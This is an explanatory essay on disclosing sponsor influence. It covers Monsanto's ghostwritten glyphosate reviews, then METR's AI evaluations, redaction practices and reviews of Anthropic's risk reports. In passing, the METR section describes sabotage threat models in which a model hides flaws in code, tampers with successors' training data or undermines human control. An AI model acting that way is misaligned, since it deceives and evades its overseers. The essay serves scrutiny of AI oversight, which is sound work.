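A ghostwriter may do the same work as a medical writer, but the article doesn't mention the ghostwriter. Company scientists who choose the studies, interpret them and draft the text meet the first two of the ICMJE's conditions for authorship. The ICMJE wants anyone who meets the first condition to have a chance to meet the others, so a sponsor shouldn't keep a scientist off the author list by leaving the final approval to someone else.

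The committee's passage on acknowledgements does not require authors to say who paid the writer. Authors report their funding and financial ties separately, and the committee has just revised its advice on listing funding sources, according to The Publication Plan's *ICMJE Recommendations 2026 update* (2026). *Frequency and Characteristics of Trials Using Medical Writer Support* examined 270 articles from leading cancer journals and found that those with medical writers were more likely to reach favourable conclusions, but the link disappeared once the researchers took account of who had funded the studies. An acknowledgement that names a freelance writer but not the drug company paying her may therefore leave out the more useful information.

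The 2026 revision also added a section on AI. Authors who use a chatbot for writing help should describe this in the acknowledgements, and they can't list the chatbot as an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. Journals expect authors to disclose writing help from both people and software, whereas Australian courts may require an expert to disclose a chatbot's drafting but not a solicitor's.

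### Monsanto and the 2000 review

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Roundup, a weedkiller developed by Monsanto, which Bayer bought in 2018. In April 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of its safety by Gary Williams, a pathologist at New York Medical College, and the toxicologists Robert Kroes and Ian Munro. They concluded that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans" under present and expected conditions of use.

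A review like this relies on earlier studies, and readers depend heavily on its authors' judgement about which to include and how much weight to give each. Undark's *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026) quotes the acknowledgements, in which the three authors thanked Monsanto scientists for "significant contributions to the development of exposure assessments" and for "many other discussions". They also named "key personnel" at the company who had "provided scientific support". Most readers would probably assume that these people supplied data and answered questions.

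In 2017 a lawsuit by people who blamed Roundup for their non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a type of cancer, made Monsanto's internal emails public. In a 2015 email about how to produce a new paper cheaply, company scientist William Heydens suggested that Monsanto could do the writing and outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He reminded his colleague that "that is how we handled" the 2000 review.

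Alexander Kaurov, a researcher in New Zealand, and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, described other emails in an essay for Undark (2025). In them, Monsanto employees praised one another for their work on the manuscript, including "writing" it. One employee hoped it would become "'the' reference on Roundup and glyphosate safety".

Heydens was recalling a 15-year-old paper, and even by his account the three authors edited the text. His remark does not identify which passages Monsanto wrote. New York Medical College said in 2017 that it had found "no evidence" that Williams broke its policy against signing ghostwritten papers. But Heydens was writing privately to someone who had also worked on the review, so he had little reason to exaggerate, and his account is consistent with the praise for "writing" the review.

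The review had been cited 614 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). Kaurov and Oreskes found that it was among the most cited 0.1% of articles on glyphosate, and that researchers and policymakers kept citing it without criticism after the emails came out. Government assessments of glyphosate had also cited it.

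### Why the editor retracted the review

Kaurov and Oreskes asked the journal to retract the review in July 2025. Martin van den Berg, one of its two chief editors, said theirs was the first complaint he had received, and that the journal could have acted as early as 2017. His retraction notice appeared online that November.

Most of van den Berg's concerns were about Monsanto employees who had apparently helped write the article without being listed as authors. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) reports his objection that the conclusions about cancer relied entirely on unpublished Monsanto studies, although other research existed. The authors may also have received undisclosed payments from Monsanto. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics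 problems*, the editors had "lost confidence in the results and conclusions of the article". Van den Berg wrote to Williams, the only author still alive, but got no answer.

Bayer replied that the acknowledgements had properly described Monsanto's involvement, which "did not rise to the level of authorship". It added that regulators around the world had done their own assessments of glyphosate and found that it was safe when used as directed and did not cause cancer.

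In July 2026, 66 researchers demanded that the journal reverse its decision. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, called it censorship to retract a paper without scientific flaws. They argued that the missing studies were proprietary, that the paper had disclosed its authors' lack of access to them, and that later reviewers who had all the data reached similar conclusions. Van den Berg had already told Retraction Watch that the retraction would stand.

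The group's organiser, Christopher Borgert, is a pharmacologist who has consulted for Monsanto and Bayer. He told Undark he would expect Monsanto employees to have given the three authors written summaries of the studies. If the employees did the writing and the authors only signed, he said, the employees "probably should have been authors". But he would not call that ghostwriting, because the paper named the employees. He also said that the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had looked into the matter and that none of its reviewers had been confused about Monsanto's relationship with the authors.

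Readers could see from the named employees that Monsanto was involved, but not that it may have drafted the assessment of its own product. EFSA could also compare the review with 20 years of later research, but scientists who cite a review to avoid reading dozens of studies depend much more on the people who wrote it.

Borgert and colleagues are right that misleading credits don't make a conclusion false. The retraction does not show that glyphosate causes cancer, and the US Environmental Protection Agency still said in June 2026 that it was unlikely to. Van den Berg objected to the choice of evidence as well as the authorship. If authorship had been the only problem, a correction naming the Monsanto writers might have been enough, but without an answer from Williams, van den Berg would have struggled to work out how to correct the credits.

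### The panel that Monsanto said it had left alone

In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Monsanto paid a consulting firm, Intertek, to assemble a panel of scientists to review that decision. Munro was working at Intertek, then called Cantox, when he signed the 2000 review.

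*Critical Reviews in Toxicology* published the panel's five papers in September 2016 as "An Independent Review of the Carcinogenic Potential of Glyphosate". Sixteen people signed the overview paper, *A review of the carcinogenic potential of glyphosate* (Williams, Aardema and colleagues, 2016), which concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in humans. Williams was the pathologist who had led the earlier review, which the panel cited as part of its evidence that glyphosate does not damage genes.

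The authors' declaration of interest was long and in many ways candid. They disclosed that Monsanto had funded the work and that ten of the 16 authors had been consultants to the company, two of whom had also been its employees. They also stated that the panelists "were not directly contacted by the Monsanto Company" and that no Monsanto employee or lawyer had "reviewed any of the Expert Panel's manuscripts prior to submission to the journal".

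Neither statement was accurate. The frank details around them probably made them easier to believe.

The journal's normal checks had not caught the problem. Its editor, Roger McClellan, had repeatedly told the authors that each paper needed an accurate and complete declaration. Outside reviewers, 27 in all, had read one or more of the papers, but reviewers can't tell from a manuscript who has edited it.

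In March 2017 a reporter for *Science* asked whether Monsanto had written any part of one of the papers. Staff at the publisher, Taylor & Francis, drafted a reply quoting the authors' false declaration that no Monsanto employee had reviewed the manuscripts. The draft is in emails that McClellan later had to produce in litigation.

More of Monsanto's emails became public that summer, and Taylor & Francis began questioning the authors. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of the pesticide industry, obtained the publisher's correspondence. The group's *Emails Reveal Science Publisher Found Papers On Herbicide Safety Should Be Retracted* reports that some authors still did not fully disclose Monsanto's role when the publisher first asked.

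### Retract or correct

Charles Whalley, who managed the publisher's medical journals, concluded in May 2018 that three of the five papers had to be retracted. In an email to McClellan the following month, Whalley (2018) wrote that the authors had "misrepresented rather than simply omitted" the sponsor's involvement. He called this misconduct and said it could not be explained by a misunderstanding of detail.

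McClellan refused to agree. In the emails between McClellan and Whalley (2018), he accepted that the declarations were "not fully adequate" but insisted that the science was sound. He wrote that retraction would do irreparable harm to the authors, the journal, the publisher and himself, and would remove a valuable analysis from public view. He had known for years that some of the authors worked for Monsanto, and he thought earlier papers had made it clear who funded the work.

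He also wrote that all 16 authors had attested that there was no outside influence from Monsanto. That was weak support, because the same people had just had to withdraw their earlier assurances. The known ties to Monsanto also did not excuse a declaration that specifically denied any company review.

In July McClellan warned that the first trial over Roundup was under way, which made a retraction "quite sensitive". He urged Whalley to correct the declarations instead, which is largely what happened. On 26 September 2018, a month after the jury returned a $289 million verdict against Monsanto, Critical Reviews in Toxicology (2018) published a formal expression of concern. Authors had agreed on corrections to three papers by then, and corrections to the other two followed.

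According to the corrected declaration in Critical Reviews in Toxicology, Monsanto paid two panelists, John Acquavella and Larry Kier, directly through consulting contracts. Heydens, who wrote the 2015 email, reviewed a preliminary draft of the overview paper and the final manuscript. He proposed wording changes but, the authors maintained, did not comment on the panel's views or findings. The authors apologised for any errors or omissions, but the editor and publisher said they had never received an adequate explanation.

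Monsanto replied in Bloomberg's *Monsanto's Role in Roundup Safety Study Is Corrected by Journal* that its influence had been "non-substantive". A spokesman cited formatting help and a history of glyphosate regulation as examples, and said the scientific conclusions were the authors' alone. Bloomberg reported that the internal emails showed Monsanto scientists were heavily involved in organising, reviewing and editing the drafts.

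The corrected declaration may understate the effect of edits to the wording. Such edits could make a paper's criticism of the IARC harsher or milder without changing its conclusion, as with the words "almost always" in New Aim v Leung.

A lawsuit exposed Monsanto's involvement in both the 2000 review and the Intertek papers, but one disclosure held up better than the other once the emails came out. The acknowledgement of "scientific support" in 2000 was so vague that Bayer can still defend it as accurate. The 2016 declaration made specific claims that the publisher could check against what the authors later admitted, and nobody at the journal defended them afterwards. Authors who must say exactly what a sponsor did or didn't do can still lie, but they take a bigger risk.

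### Two more papers under investigation

Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reported in June that Taylor & Francis was examining two papers that the 2016 panel relied on, a 2013 review by Kier and David Kirkland and a 2015 review led by Helmut Greim. Kaurov, Oreskes and a colleague, Jason MacLean, had asked the journal to seek their retraction. Kaurov thinks regulators have relied on these two more than on the retracted paper.

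Kirkland said his paper "was not ghostwritten" and pointed out that he and Kier had declared sole responsibility for its writing and content. One of Greim's co-authors also stood by their work. Bayer called the allegations "absurd" and noted that Greim's paper had listed a Monsanto employee, David Saltmiras, as an author. It also objected that one of the critics was a paid expert for people suing the company, as MacLean has been.

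In his 2015 email, Heydens named Greim, Kier and Kirkland as scientists who might sign a paper written by Monsanto, but he was proposing a new paper, and the one by Kier and Kirkland had come out two years earlier. Kier and Kirkland's own declaration can't settle the matter either, because both men were also listed as authors on the 2016 overview. Saltmiras's case is different because he was openly listed as an author. If he did an author's share of the work, that is what the ICMJE asks for, and readers could allow for his employer's interest.

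### How common ghost authorship is

Researchers usually measure ghost authorship, which is broader than ghostwriting. It covers anyone who contributed enough to the research or the writing to deserve authorship but was not listed. A statistician who analysed the data and went unnamed would count.

Most studies of ghost authorship rely on authors to report it. In an early confidential survey, researchers asked corresponding authors about articles that six medical journals published in 1996 and got answers for 809 of them, a response rate of 69%. Gøtzsche and colleagues, in *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials* (2007), put the share with ghost authors at 13%, while *A portrait of commissioned literature* (2026) gives 11% for the same survey. Gøtzsche and colleagues thought the true figure was probably higher, since authors may not want to admit to hidden help.

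They tried to avoid that problem by comparing documents. They took 44 drug-company trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995, and checked whether the people who wrote the plans and analysed the data were listed as authors on the published articles. In 75% of the trials, at least one of those people was missing. That is far above the survey's figure, but the sample contained only trials that companies had started, so the result is weak evidence about medical research in general.

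Another estimate, based on a list of articles that emerged in a lawsuit involving Pfizer, suggested that communication companies hired by Pfizer had managed between 18% and 40% of the articles about its antidepressant Zoloft. *A portrait of commissioned literature* describes all these results as old and attributes the lack of a reliable total to the medical writing industry's secrecy.

A more recent survey, *And the credit goes to …* (2022), asked social scientists which people had done each task on a paper and compared the answers with the ICMJE's conditions for authorship. Of 1,878 papers, 64 (about 3.4%) had at least one ghost author. Companies have less reason to influence most social science, so this does not show that the problem has shrunk in medicine.

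The same survey found that about 43% of papers had at least one honorary author, someone listed as an author who had not contributed enough to qualify. Ghostwritten papers often have honorary authors too, because the company needs a respectable name to replace its own.

Reported rates of honorary authorship depend heavily on how survey teams ask about it. *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences* (2024) combined 19 surveys, all of low quality. When researchers saw the ICMJE's authorship conditions and judged whether their co-authors met them, 18% reported an honorary author. When they instead described what each co-author had done, and the survey team applied the conditions, the figure was 51%. The surveys covered different people, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. But editors would probably learn more by asking who wrote the first draft than by asking whether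 everyone listed deserves authorship.

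## METR's evaluations: from company approval to editorial independence

METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, voluntarily describes in its reports how developers influenced them, whereas it took a lawsuit to reveal how Monsanto had edited papers about its own product. Since 2023, METR's descriptions have become more detailed, and developers have lost some of their power over what it publishes, though not steadily.

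Beth Barnes founded METR in 2022 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI. She had been one of the company's most openly critical employees and, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, thought a neutral outside organisation should develop tests for AI. METR began as part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and separated from it in December 2023. It mainly studies AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, and asks whether their developers might lose control of them.

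### Free evaluations and free access

METR's funding comes from donations by foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and from a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted money from AI companies. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, so it does not need to sell its evaluations.

METR also refuses donations from employees of the companies that build the most advanced models, though it did not always have this rule. In an undated fundraising post, Barnes wrote that METR would take gifts from individual employees, but not from senior decision-makers, and only if these gifts made up less than half of its funding. She listed them among METR's conflicting incentives.

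Her other example was free use of the companies' models, which METR still has. The companies give it access and free tokens, the units of text they normally charge customers for. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It could replace a lost donor, but only OpenAI can let it test an unreleased OpenAI model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026) described a "lopsided power dynamic" between outside evaluators and the companies they assess.

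On its website, METR lists 15 evaluation reports on particular models since March 2023. It labels 12 of them "partnership" and three "no company involvement". Those three are about models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. The labels are useful, but "partnership" could mean that the developer only provided access to a model or that it edited the report.

### From confidential pilots to published approval notes

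METR first tested models for developers in 2023, when it worked on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under confidentiality agreements. Some people took these tests for audits, but METR later said that nobody should consider it to have "audited" either model. There was no formal expectation that its findings would affect the decision to release them, and it lacked the access for a proper evaluation. OpenAI acknowledged some of the limits on access in its system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model and its safety tests. The testers had not been able to train GPT-4 further for particular tasks, and they had not seen the final version.

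By August 2025 METR could publish a full report on GPT-5, but it needed OpenAI's permission. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, explains that the testing before release was confidential and publications therefore required the company's prior approval. METR disclosed OpenAI's review in a "note on independence" with a footnote. Lucas Sato, a member of its staff, then explained in an online comment what METR had redacted:

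- details and specific wording from a checklist of questions that METR had put to OpenAI
- some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August

He added that none of this had affected the conclusions or tone. His list is short and reveals no secrets, but readers learn more from it than they would from a general assurance. It would have been more useful in the report itself, because few people who rely on an evaluation will look for corrections and additions in a comment thread.

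In November 2025, METR wrote in its next report on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that "OpenAI's comms and legal team required review and approval of this post." A footnote described an "informal understanding" that OpenAI would check for confidential information and would not judge the safety conclusions. METR said the review had not led it to change its conclusions, takeaways or tone, or to make any other changes it "considered problematic". But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

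METR was candid in separating the legal right from the informal understanding, because OpenAI's good behaviour on one occasion does not bind it on the next. The footnote still leaves open whether METR made changes it considered harmless, which readers can't judge for themselves. It is also odd that a check for trade secrets needed the communications team, which usually looks after a company's public image. There may be an ordinary explanation, such as coordinating the announcement, but METR did not give one.

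OpenAI also contributed to the substance of the report, because METR relied on its answers to the checklist. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), similar answers about GPT-5 had made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. The November report includes a table that pairs each of METR's key assumptions with a summary of what OpenAI had told it. For example, OpenAI had said that it put no direct training pressure on the model to hide its reasoning. METR stated that it had not verified the answers and was assuming they were true. For one assumption, the table lists only that OpenAI "shared confidential information", so readers cannot tell what the evidence was.

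METR's forecast allowed 60 days for the time a company might use a model internally before release. METR explained that it chose this figure before OpenAI gave it any information on the subject, and that confidential information it received later made it more confident in the final estimate. English courts ask for something similar when they require experts to separate the facts they know from those they assume.

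In June 2026, METR (2026) attached a nearly identical note and footnote to its report on a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Standard wording saves effort and makes it easy to see that the terms had not changed. But readers can't tell from it how many changes, if any, OpenAI requested to the GPT-5.6 Sol report, or whether it requested more than in November.

### A summary that Anthropic could edit

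METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release that September, under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted a summary for the system card, Anthropic had a chance to "review and edit the text", and METR approved the final version. METR then published the same text on its own site, with a note explaining these arrangements.

The arrangement looks a little like the one in New Aim v Leung, with the roles reversed. In that case, solicitors drafted the words of the expert, Lindy Chen, and she approved them. METR drafted its own words, but Anthropic, which had an interest in them, could change them. Having the independent party write the first draft is safer, since METR at least had to work out its own view before Anthropic commented. METR also told readers who drafted, who could edit and who approved the text, information that Chen's report did not include. But METR did not say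 whether Anthropic edited any sentences, or which ones.

The system card also shows how a developer can lose an evaluator's caveats when it summarizes a finding. METR wrote that it had collected evidence about the model's ability to do AI research and had not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. In the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company assessed those abilities itself and then wrote, "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination." This may well be true, but someone who reads only the summary won't learn that METR had set itself a narrower task.

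### Tests that the developer writes up itself

Many outside tests never lead to a report by the testers. The Future of Life Institute compared practice at eight developers, using the companies' publications and survey answers. Google DeepMind had outside organisations test Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, and paid them for their time. The organisations chose their own methods, which ranged from manual attempts to provoke bad behaviour to large automated tests, and gave the company their analyses, raw data and test materials. Google DeepMind's own experts then reviewed the model's outputs, rated the severity of any harm and wrote the reports. The company described the kinds of organisation it had used but did not name any.

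Google DeepMind takes responsibility for its own text, so this isn't ghostwriting. But mentioning outside testers makes the results more credible, and readers can't check what the testers thought of those results. Two people can agree on what a chatbot wrote about a dangerous chemical and disagree about how much it would help a criminal. Google DeepMind rated the severity itself, which is the part of the work where an outsider's independence would matter most. A tester who disagreed might also find it hard to object in public, since people outside the company may not know the tester was involved.

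According to the institute, OpenAI gave evaluators more of a role. It wrote its own summaries of their main findings and asked the evaluators to confirm the facts before release. This reverses an accuracy review, since the outsider checks the developer's draft. OpenAI also published excerpts that it had agreed on or written with evaluators, but it had the final say over what went into its system cards. Anthropic also wrote its own summary of an evaluator's findings for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

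Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also let evaluators publish separately, after a company review and possible redactions. OpenAI did not require approval if an evaluator ran its tests independently on the released model, and the Chinese developer Z.ai reported that evaluators could publish without approval after release. A separate publication lets readers compare the evaluator's account with the developer's, and it gives the evaluator more room to explain a disagreement than a paragraph in a system card does.

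### How METR produced the Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026, a month before its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR published a more independent report, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It was the first report under a plan that METR (2025) announced in late 2025 to assess whole companies instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into public reports on the industry.

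The work went through five stages:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report.
5. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft that was not yet final.

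The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR described sharing the draft with them as a courtesy and a notice, and after they commented, it made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. In its posts about the report, METR wrote that the participants "had no editorial control".

In a footnote to the executive summary, METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements but wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. One reason is that a company could leave without anyone announcing it, any time before it approved the first piece of its own non-public information for the report.

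A company had to decide whether to drop out before it saw the public draft, which contained METR's verdict on the industry. But it could first read METR's private report about itself, which would have given it a fair idea of what to expect from the public one. If it disliked the private report, it could have kept its own case out of the public one. This is less power than a veto, since the report on the other companies would still appear. But it could still make the industry look safer than it was, because the company with the most to hide would have the most reason to drop out.

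Nothing in METR's account suggests that a company left, but if one had, outsiders would probably not have found out. Under the confidentiality policy METR (2026) described in February, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with on a non-public model, and they refer to the model by a codename.

### What the redaction summary statement tells readers

In a one-sentence "Redaction summary statement" at the top of the report, METR states that, apart from what the report explicitly notes, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions" from any participating company.

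With this statement, METR tells readers whether the material a company removed would change the verdict, which is what most of them want to know. METR is well placed to judge because it saw the material, so a reader who trusts METR can rely on its conclusions without seeing everything behind them. If an important redaction had no explanation elsewhere, METR would have had to qualify the statement, much as an accountant qualifies an audit opinion when something is wrong with the accounts.

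But the statement depends on what METR considers important. The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted a redaction only if it considered it "highly relevant" to its conclusions about risk, which it admitted was a subjective judgement. It also disclosed that "a number of interesting pieces of color" supporting its main claims had been removed without a note in the text.

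Suppose METR concluded that staff at one company sometimes skipped a security check, and knew of five occasions, but the company let it describe only two. METR could still truthfully state its conclusion without qualifying it, but readers would think the conclusion was based on two incidents. A reader who knew about all five might call them a habit and reach a harsher conclusion than METR did.

This matters more if experts disagree about how to draw conclusions from the evidence, and Ajeya Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that they do. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, called the science of losing control of AI "nascent", with no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. She warned against having to rely on "opaque judgment" when developing safety standards. If she is right, a redaction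 that is unimportant to METR's reasoning could be important to another expert's.

Even if METR's judgement were perfect, the statement could not reveal some things. It covers only the participating companies, so it would have been equally true if a fifth company had left halfway through. It concerns information that METR had seen and then removed, which excludes changes of wording and anything a company never showed METR. It also doesn't give the number of redactions for any company, so readers can't tell whether a company removed one paragraph or 30.

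METR could easily have fixed the last of these by adding a line such as "Company A removed four passages and Company B none; we asked for one to be restored." This would have exposed no secrets, although the companies might have objected to the comparison.

### Influence without a veto

METR did not push harder because its work depends on strong relationships with the companies. It wrote that this had affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. The results included the silent exit and a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

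METR sometimes dropped a criticism of a company that it could not firmly support and that had little bearing on its main assessment. Any good editor would cut such a claim, but METR may have been less strict with weak claims that made a company look good, and it did not say whether it had applied the same test to those. It mentioned the dropped claims in the middle of a paragraph about keeping on good terms with the companies, which suggests it saw some connection between dropping them and preserving those relationships.

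A commenter on METR's post about the report thought this footnote might be the report's most important part, and wrote that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That seems right for 2026, when no company had to take part. It also explains why removing the approval right did not remove the companies' influence, since an evaluator that needs their cooperation next time may still decide in advance to avoid some disagreements with them.

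METR's decision not to compare the companies may have affected the public more than any single redaction. A customer or regulator might reasonably want to know which of the four was most careful. METR may have had to avoid comparisons to get all four to take part, and a report on the whole industry was probably worth that omission. But the companies' interests influenced this choice about scope, and readers know about it only because METR told them.

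METR stood by its conclusions despite all this and called for clearer standards on what companies must disclose to assessors and to the public. *Progress Report March* (2026), METR's update for its supporters, described the Frontier Risk Report as "the most rigorous independent assessment" of catastrophic risks from AI development to date. The update praised the depth of METR's access but did not repeat the admissions about silent exits, redactions and relationships, so donors who read only the update would have had a more favorable picture than people who read the footnote.

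### METR's terms since October 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that as recently as 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control, in private negotiations, over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

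METR published its own terms on 14 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that, under these terms, developers should let evaluators interview staff in private, allow timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports on companies.

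The next day, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its employees. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or its practices. It can require redactions on narrowly defined grounds, and METR may publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted content.

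That last right could do a lot to correct the weakness of the redaction summary statement. Under the earlier arrangement, a redaction METR thought unreasonable might go unmentioned if it did not affect the conclusions. METR can now tell readers that it disagrees, and Anthropic has to consider how the disagreement will look.

Anthropic also wrote that an evaluator should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of that test. It is harder to call six people who work on Anthropic's computers in Anthropic's offices operationally independent.

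Evaluators who are new to Anthropic get less freedom. The company plans three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first do narrowly scoped work and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started there. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly. METR is in the third, with deeper access and similar publication rights. Anthropic's reason for requiring approval is that new evaluators are still learning how its models work. But newcomers have the least reputation to protect them in a dispute, so they may have a greater need than METR for the right to publish without approval.

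METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports that autumn already reflected the change. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the old terms and disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed it. METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in November 2026 under terms that gave it the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

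OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's earlier promise to give them the same access as employees. Apollo Research, one of the three, published some of its terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

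Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This keeps careless remarks from being reported as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that Apollo can get only by talking to people. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so that readers at least know where to be suspicious.

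## METR's reviews of Anthropic: two versions and heavy redactions

METR also reviews Anthropic's reports on how likely its own models are to contribute to a catastrophe. METR reads each report with the confidential passages included, and the two organisations publish the report and the review.

Anthropic first tried this in October 2025, with a report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described it as practice for duties that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose. Anthropic released it with an internal review and one by METR. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had shared both redacted and unredacted drafts.

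In spring 2026 METR reviewed two more of Anthropic's risk assessments and published two reviews of each. One covered the text Anthropic originally sent, and the other took account of changes Anthropic made, or planned to make, after reading METR's comments.

### What readers learn from a pair of reviews

The first pair was about sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might hide a flaw in a program or tamper with its successors' training data.

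According to the timeline in the appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic sent a small METR team its draft report, with the proposed redactions, on 11 February. The team asked about more than two dozen points and sent back a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic supplied a revised report on 3 March. METR updated its review the next day and published both versions of the review on 12 March. METR recommends the February version because it covers the report "as originally received".

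The March version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* has two fewer significant issues and six fewer minor ones than the other version. METR calls an issue significant if it creates real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the main conclusion. One of the two missing significant issues was that Anthropic, in arguing that its training was unlikely to give the model dangerous goals, had mostly considered reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. METR pointed out that such goals might also come from other stages of training. The other was that Anthropic had not clearly stated, in a testable form, which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage.

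METR published the second pair in May. It was about whether Opus 4.6 could automate scientific research, including AI research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 of its staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five initially gave answers other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

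METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains what was wrong with that summary. Anthropic had told METR privately that one of the five never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". METR thought Anthropic should have reported 15 negative answers and one missing answer.

| What METR judged | Review of the original text | Updated review |
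|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals (March) | Mostly agree; significant issues with the analysis | Agree; analysis sufficient |
| Number of claims that examples of the model's bad behaviour put in doubt (March) | Three | Two |
| Presentation of the evidence on automated research (May) | Significant issue: a missing answer counted as a "no" | No issues |
| The risk of catastrophe is very low (both pairs) | Agree | Agree |

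If METR had published only a final review, readers would have learned that Anthropic presented its evidence on automated research well, but not that the company had miscounted its most important survey in its own favour. The error was small, but a risk report is also evidence of how carefully a company thinks about danger when nobody is checking. Anthropic's February report also had two sections on chemical and biological weapons that METR did not review. Readers who know what METR found in the research section have reason to read those two more sceptically.

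METR also missed the miscount at first. It wrote in both March reviews that all five people had changed their answers to negative ones. It learned that this was wrong only after Anthropic shared more material for the May review.

In the updated May review, METR still criticized Anthropic's staff survey harshly. It objected that the lowest probability staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as anything below 50%, and that Anthropic had introduced the survey as one of its main means of "ruling out or in" a higher level of risk. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. In the original review, METR wrote that with only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

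The two reviews and the appendix do not fully explain what changed between versions. In February, METR wrote that the changes in scale and training since the previous model "are significant enough" that the older model's behaviour offers no strong assurance about the new one. In March, it wrote that they are "plausibly significant enough". The appendix mentions that METR updated the text on a few issues but lists only the issues it removed entirely, so readers have to find this change themselves. The reason for the change is also unclear. METR may have found Anthropic's revisions persuasive, or it may have been protecting confidential information, because Anthropic's check before publication led METR to rephrase one passage on the same subject.

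The appendix also doesn't explain how Anthropic dealt with most of the objections. For example, METR objected that Anthropic gave no reason to think poisoned training data would struggle to compete with ordinary data. Anthropic could have satisfied METR by supplying a reason or by deleting the claim. Readers would have to compare the two versions of Anthropic's report to find out which it did.

### Four criteria for judging redactions

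Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of the sabotage report. METR read all five and assessed them on four criteria, which it had also used in the 2025 pilot:

- **Scope:** the general nature and extent of the redactions.
- **Justification:** whether METR agrees with the reasons that the company gives publicly.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
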